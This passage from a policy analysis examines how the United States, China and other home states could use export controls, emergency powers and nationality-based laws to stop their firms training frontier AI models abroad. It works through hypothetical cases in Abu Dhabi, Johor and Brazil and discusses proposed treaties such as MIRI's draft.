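Resistance has tended to succeed when the host state had another supplier or comparable leverage. Western Europe in 1982 and China in 2025 had such leverage and made the United States change course. The EU lacked it in 2018, and its companies obeyed American sanctions despite an EU law forbidding them to. The protests over the AI Diffusion Rule are a partial exception, but the protesters had help from American companies and senators. Japan and the Netherlands also had leverage, but instead of resisting, they used it to get better terms for a policy they partly supported.

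Nine rows are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent. The last three include reactions to a single regulation within three weeks, and the 1982 and 2018 cases did not involve AI. Governments may also refuse requests privately, which would make cooperation look more common than it is. Malaysia could provide a better test if Huawei began offering large numbers of competitive chips to data centers in Johor, because the country's other interests would stay much the same.

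## Could these powers stop a state's own firms from building frontier AI abroad?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop frontier training, meaning training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Each government would have to stop its companies from doing this work at home, where it can inspect data centers and arrest people, and also in places like Abu Dhabi or Johor. Otherwise companies would just move the training to countries that had not signed the agreement.

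Neither the United States nor China limits how capable a model its companies may train in another country. Most of the existing American rules are meant to keep technology from rivals, and some help American companies build abroad. China's rules are mainly meant to keep Chinese technology from passing to foreigners. The powers behind these rules could still help to enforce an agreement, but using some of them would require new regulations, and using others would require new statutes.

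### The exemption for American companies

The clearest example of favoring American companies is an exemption in the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule introduced a license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempted companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report to BIS instead.

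The exemption lifts only the license requirement for those five destinations. An American operator in Johor still needs a license to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The exemption also doesn't cover the Gulf, where an older license requirement applies to both American and foreign buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not make the exemption depend on what the American company trains. This fits its earlier reasoning from January 2025, when it wrote that American developers might need large clusters abroad for the United States to keep its lead in AI. Under an agreement to stop frontier training, the US government would have to refuse chips to the same companies it now exempts.

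The reports could still help BIS decide which sites to inspect first, because they should record how many new chips American companies receive in each of the five countries. But officials can't tell from a chip count whether a company is using the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### The control on model weights

The United States has tried once to control AI models themselves. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights secret) trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability. It thought a lower threshold would be ineffective, because companies already stored less capable models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

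BIS wanted to prevent the theft of model weights. Anyone who has the weights can easily copy them and remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons, so a single leak could be permanent. Training an equivalent model from scratch would take thousands of advanced chips.

The control also covered weights made abroad. Its product rule treated a data center like a factory. If the data center or a major component of it consisted of advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR, the weights it produced were subject to the EAR too. The rule had several exceptions:

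- Open models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt.
- Closed models were exempt if their developers had used less computation than it would take to match the best open model.
- Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could keep weights almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, if the storage site met certain security standards.

For most other companies, officials would presume that they should refuse a license.

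These exceptions made sense for preventing theft, but they would undermine an agreement to stop frontier training. A lab could have avoided the control by publishing its model. If a Chinese lab had released a better open model, BIS would have had to stop controlling any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the open one. The control also covered moving the weights but not training the model. An American lab could have trained a model in Norway and brought the weights home without a license, because only a transfer from one foreign country to another is a reexport.

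Another part of the rule came closer to limiting training itself. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, data center operators that BIS had approved in advance needed permission to train a model covered by the weights control outside the United States and the partner countries. The same condition applied to their parents and subsidiaries. No Gulf state was a partner country, so an approved American cloud company would have needed permission to train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, even for its own use.

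The condition allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25 percent of the original training operations. A company that had trained a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations could have used another 5 × 10^25 to fine-tune it in Abu Dhabi. It could also have run the finished model there for customers.

This condition shows that BIS can draft a rule against frontier training by American companies abroad, but it applied only to operators that had asked for approval. BIS repealed both the condition and the weights control in November 2026 without having enforced either.

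### An American lab at a Gulf campus

Suppose an American lab rents a campus in Abu Dhabi from an Emirati company and plans to train a frontier model there, and the US government has promised China that it will prevent this.

The easiest tool is the chip license, which BIS can use without a new law. BIS can refuse to license new chips for the campus, or license them on condition that nobody uses them for a training run above a set size. If the lab broke that condition, the EAR would forbid anyone who knew of the violation to keep using or servicing the chips.

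Chips already in Abu Dhabi are harder to control if their licenses have no such condition. BIS could write an end-use control on frontier training, much like the one on large rentals to Chinese companies. It would apply if the lab switched the chips from serving customers to training, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. If the lab had been training frontier models on them from the start, there might be no transfer to license, which is the same difficulty BIS would have with old rental contracts.

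BIS could also control what the lab sends to the campus. The lab's unpublished training code is usually subject to the EAR, and BIS could add it to the Commerce Control List without going to Congress, as it once did with model weights. This control would work well against a lab that develops its methods in California, but less well if its engineers wrote new code in Abu Dhabi or had already sent the old code there.

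Controls on the lab's American staff would not help under present law. Congress limited such controls to certain weapons and to foreign military, security and intelligence services, so they don't cover an American who trains a commercial model in Abu Dhabi. BIS could try to read the weapons category broadly enough to cover such work, as it did for chip factories, but Congress could avoid a dispute over that reading by adding frontier training to the list.

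Emergency powers are broader. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then prohibit transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. The lab's lease with the Emirati company fits that description. An American lab's own model is less obviously a foreign threat, although the president could cite the risk that foreigners would steal it. Courts have usually accepted presidents' judgments about what counts as an emergency, but not every measure taken in response. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs. Banning certain transactions is much safer legally because the act expressly authorizes it.

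If the lab uses an Emirati subsidiary, the United States can also order the American parent to stop it. The Treasury's investment rules, which began under the same emergency act, already require parents to take all reasonable steps to stop certain deals. The sanctions on Iran are stricter. Since 2012 they have barred most dealings with Iran by foreign companies that Americans own or control, and the American parent can be fined for a violation. A similar order on frontier training would be within the president's emergency powers if courts accepted the emergency, but a permanent ban should come from Congress.

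| Tool | What it could stop under present law | What would need a new rule or statute |
|---|---|---|
| License conditions | Frontier training on chips that BIS has yet to license | A BIS rule for chips already delivered, which might not cover an unchanged use |
| Controls on code and weights | Little, because most training code needs no license | A BIS rule listing them |
| Controls on American staff | Work for weapons or military intelligence | An act of Congress |
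| Emergency powers | The lab's lease and payments, after the president declares an emergency | An act of Congress for a lasting ban |
| Orders to the parent | The subsidiary's work, if the president uses emergency powers | An act of Congress for a lasting ban |

The United States could therefore probably stop the lab today, at least for a time. It would find it harder to stop the Emirati owner of the campus. If the owner had a copy of the code and weights and could hire enough engineers, it might continue the run after the Americans left. The United States would then be a supplier state dealing with a foreign company, and it would need the UAE's help or control over the next delivery of chips.

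Even with a treaty, Congress would probably have to pass a law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty doesn't become enforceable domestic law if it leaves that step to later legislation. The United States also has no general federal ban on training large models at home, so a ban that applied only abroad would move a lab's training from, say, Abu Dhabi back to Texas.

### A Chinese lab in Malaysia

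Suppose a Beijing lab rents 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator in Johor. China is the lab's home state, and the United States is only the supplier of the chips.

| Activity | What China could do | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab rents 5,000 H100s | Tell the lab not to sign | Refuse the operator a license |
| The lab rents 700 H100s | Same | Nothing under the present threshold |
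| The lab rents chips made without listed American technology | Same | Nothing under the EAR |
| The lab sends engineers to Johor | Keep them in China or recall them | Restrict only U.S. persons, and only for weapons or military intelligence |
| The lab has started training | Order its managers to stop | Threaten the operator with penalties or the loss of future chips |
| The founders move to Singapore and start a new company | Press them through family, investors and passports | Little, if the new company no longer meets the headquarters test |

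China could act against more of these activities, and more directly, but it has no published law that caps the size of a training run. The draft technology catalogue includes a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only as one test of whether exporting a model needs permission. The overseas investment rules would help if the lab had set up a Malaysian subsidiary, but less so if the lab rented the chips itself while working from Beijing, because an ordinary service contract may not count as an investment.

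In practice, Chinese officials could summon the lab's managers and tell them to stop, much as they reportedly advised AI researchers not to visit the United States. Such instructions can work quickly, but other countries cannot easily verify them because they are given privately. To support an international agreement, China would do better to publish a ban on AI training by Chinese companies anywhere in the world. The State Council could probably issue the ban as a regulation, as it did with the overseas investment rules.

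Whether the published US rule applies depends on who the customer is and how much computing it rents. BIS could, without a new statute, lower the computing threshold or refuse every application involving frontier training. It could not use the rule against a Malaysian company training its own frontier model, but the separate license requirement for Malaysia would give it some control over that company's new chips.

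If both governments wanted to stop the training run, their powers would complement each other well. China could act against small rentals and non-American chips, while the United States could cut off an operator that ignored China's wishes. If only the United States wanted to stop the run, the lab could look for other chips. China acting alone could still give the lab orders, but it might not find out about a rental the lab had hidden behind a foreign reseller.

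Malaysia seems less likely to object to rules from a company's own government. When Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim rejected American-style conditions on Chinese companies in December 2026, he added that if China imposed the same conditions, "that is up to the companies", according to The Straits Times. He was talking about where companies may sell chips they make in Malaysia, so this is only indirect evidence about AI training.

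The host would also have a lot of money at stake. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that the November rule may endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand. If American labs stopped renting as well, Malaysia would have more reason to seek customers from countries outside the agreement.

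### A home state that supplies no chips

Most countries don't make advanced AI chips, so they couldn't cut off anyone's supply. Suppose France joined the agreement and a French lab rented a cluster in Brazil. France would have to rely on its authority over the lab and over French citizens, and on Brazil's cooperation.

France could forbid companies formed under its law to train frontier models anywhere, and could fine a lab that broke the ban or prosecute directors who stayed in France. It would need a new statute, but nationality is a well-accepted basis for one. The lab could respond by becoming a foreign company. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Polbud, a Polish company that wanted to become a Luxembourg one, and held that EU law protects such a move even if the company leaves its actual business where it is. A French ban would therefore work better if the whole EU adopted it.

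France could also bind its citizens directly, whichever company employed them. An AI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each member to extend its criminal law to banned activities by its nationals anywhere in the world. That duty covers only individuals, so the agreement would need a separate provision for companies. A lab could still replace its French engineers with people from countries outside the agreement.

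Brazil's help would therefore be important. Its officials could enter the data center, inspect the records and turn off the machines. If Brazil refused, France could ask the United States to withhold chips, but the United States would make that decision.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) compares countries at three levels: where the chips are, which country's company owns the data center, and which country's company supplies the chips. A country may host a large data center that belongs to an American cloud company and runs on American chips, which may give the US government strong influence over it. The French lab is a harder case because its home state might have control at none of these levels.

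### What proposed agreements would do about work abroad

Researchers have mostly proposed controlling chips to deal with foreign training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect large clusters, count chips and keep them from particular users, and because only a few companies can make the best chips. They discuss an international registry that would record who holds each AI chip, so governments could track chips across borders. The reports that BIS now requires from sellers could supply data for such a registry, but only for part of the market.

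The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. Members would have to keep clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in facilities open to monitoring. They would stop sending AI chips to countries outside the treaty and could act against anyone, member or not, who was trying to build superintelligence.

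The MIRI draft therefore depends less on identifying each company's home state. A French lab in Brazil would face the same limit as a Brazilian one if Brazil had joined, and would have trouble getting chips if Brazil had not. But the draft would require far more than extending national rules abroad, because inspectors would need access to data centers in every member state.

Existing American thresholds are also much too high for a treaty of this kind. As before, assume that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A Chinese lab can rent 750 of them without the operator needing a license under the remote-access rule. To reach the draft's limit, they would take

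10^24 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 39 days.

On 16 H100s, the same run would take about five years.

### When training needs less computing

The main objection to controlling hardware is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. BIS acknowledged part of this problem in the AI Diffusion Rule, noting that secret improvements to their methods let closed-model developers get more capability from the same amount of computation.

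Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their data ended in 2023, and the plausible range was wide, at 5 to 14 months. If the eight-month figure held, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take an eighth of that two years later:

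10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

The 750 H100s could do this in about 16 months. After another 16 months of progress, they could do it in about four months. Faster progress would shorten these times.

Unlike better chips, better training methods weaken a threshold measured in TPP, because they let a lab do more with the same TPP.

This objection is much stronger against an agreement than against ordinary export controls. If the United States wants to stay ahead of Chinese labs, it can accept that last year's models become cheap to train, because labs with more chips can use the same improvements to train something better. An agreement meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability would have to keep lowering its limits, eventually covering computers that universities and ordinary businesses use. To delay this, MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make training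 more efficient. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, since a new method may exist only in a few people's heads and notebooks.

Efficiency gains do less to weaken a home state's authority over its own companies. China can forbid a Beijing lab to train a certain model whether the run takes 5,000 chips or 50, and the United States can do the same to a company in San Francisco. But smaller clusters are harder to notice, so a government would need to rely more on company records, inspections by the host state and employees willing to report a secret project.
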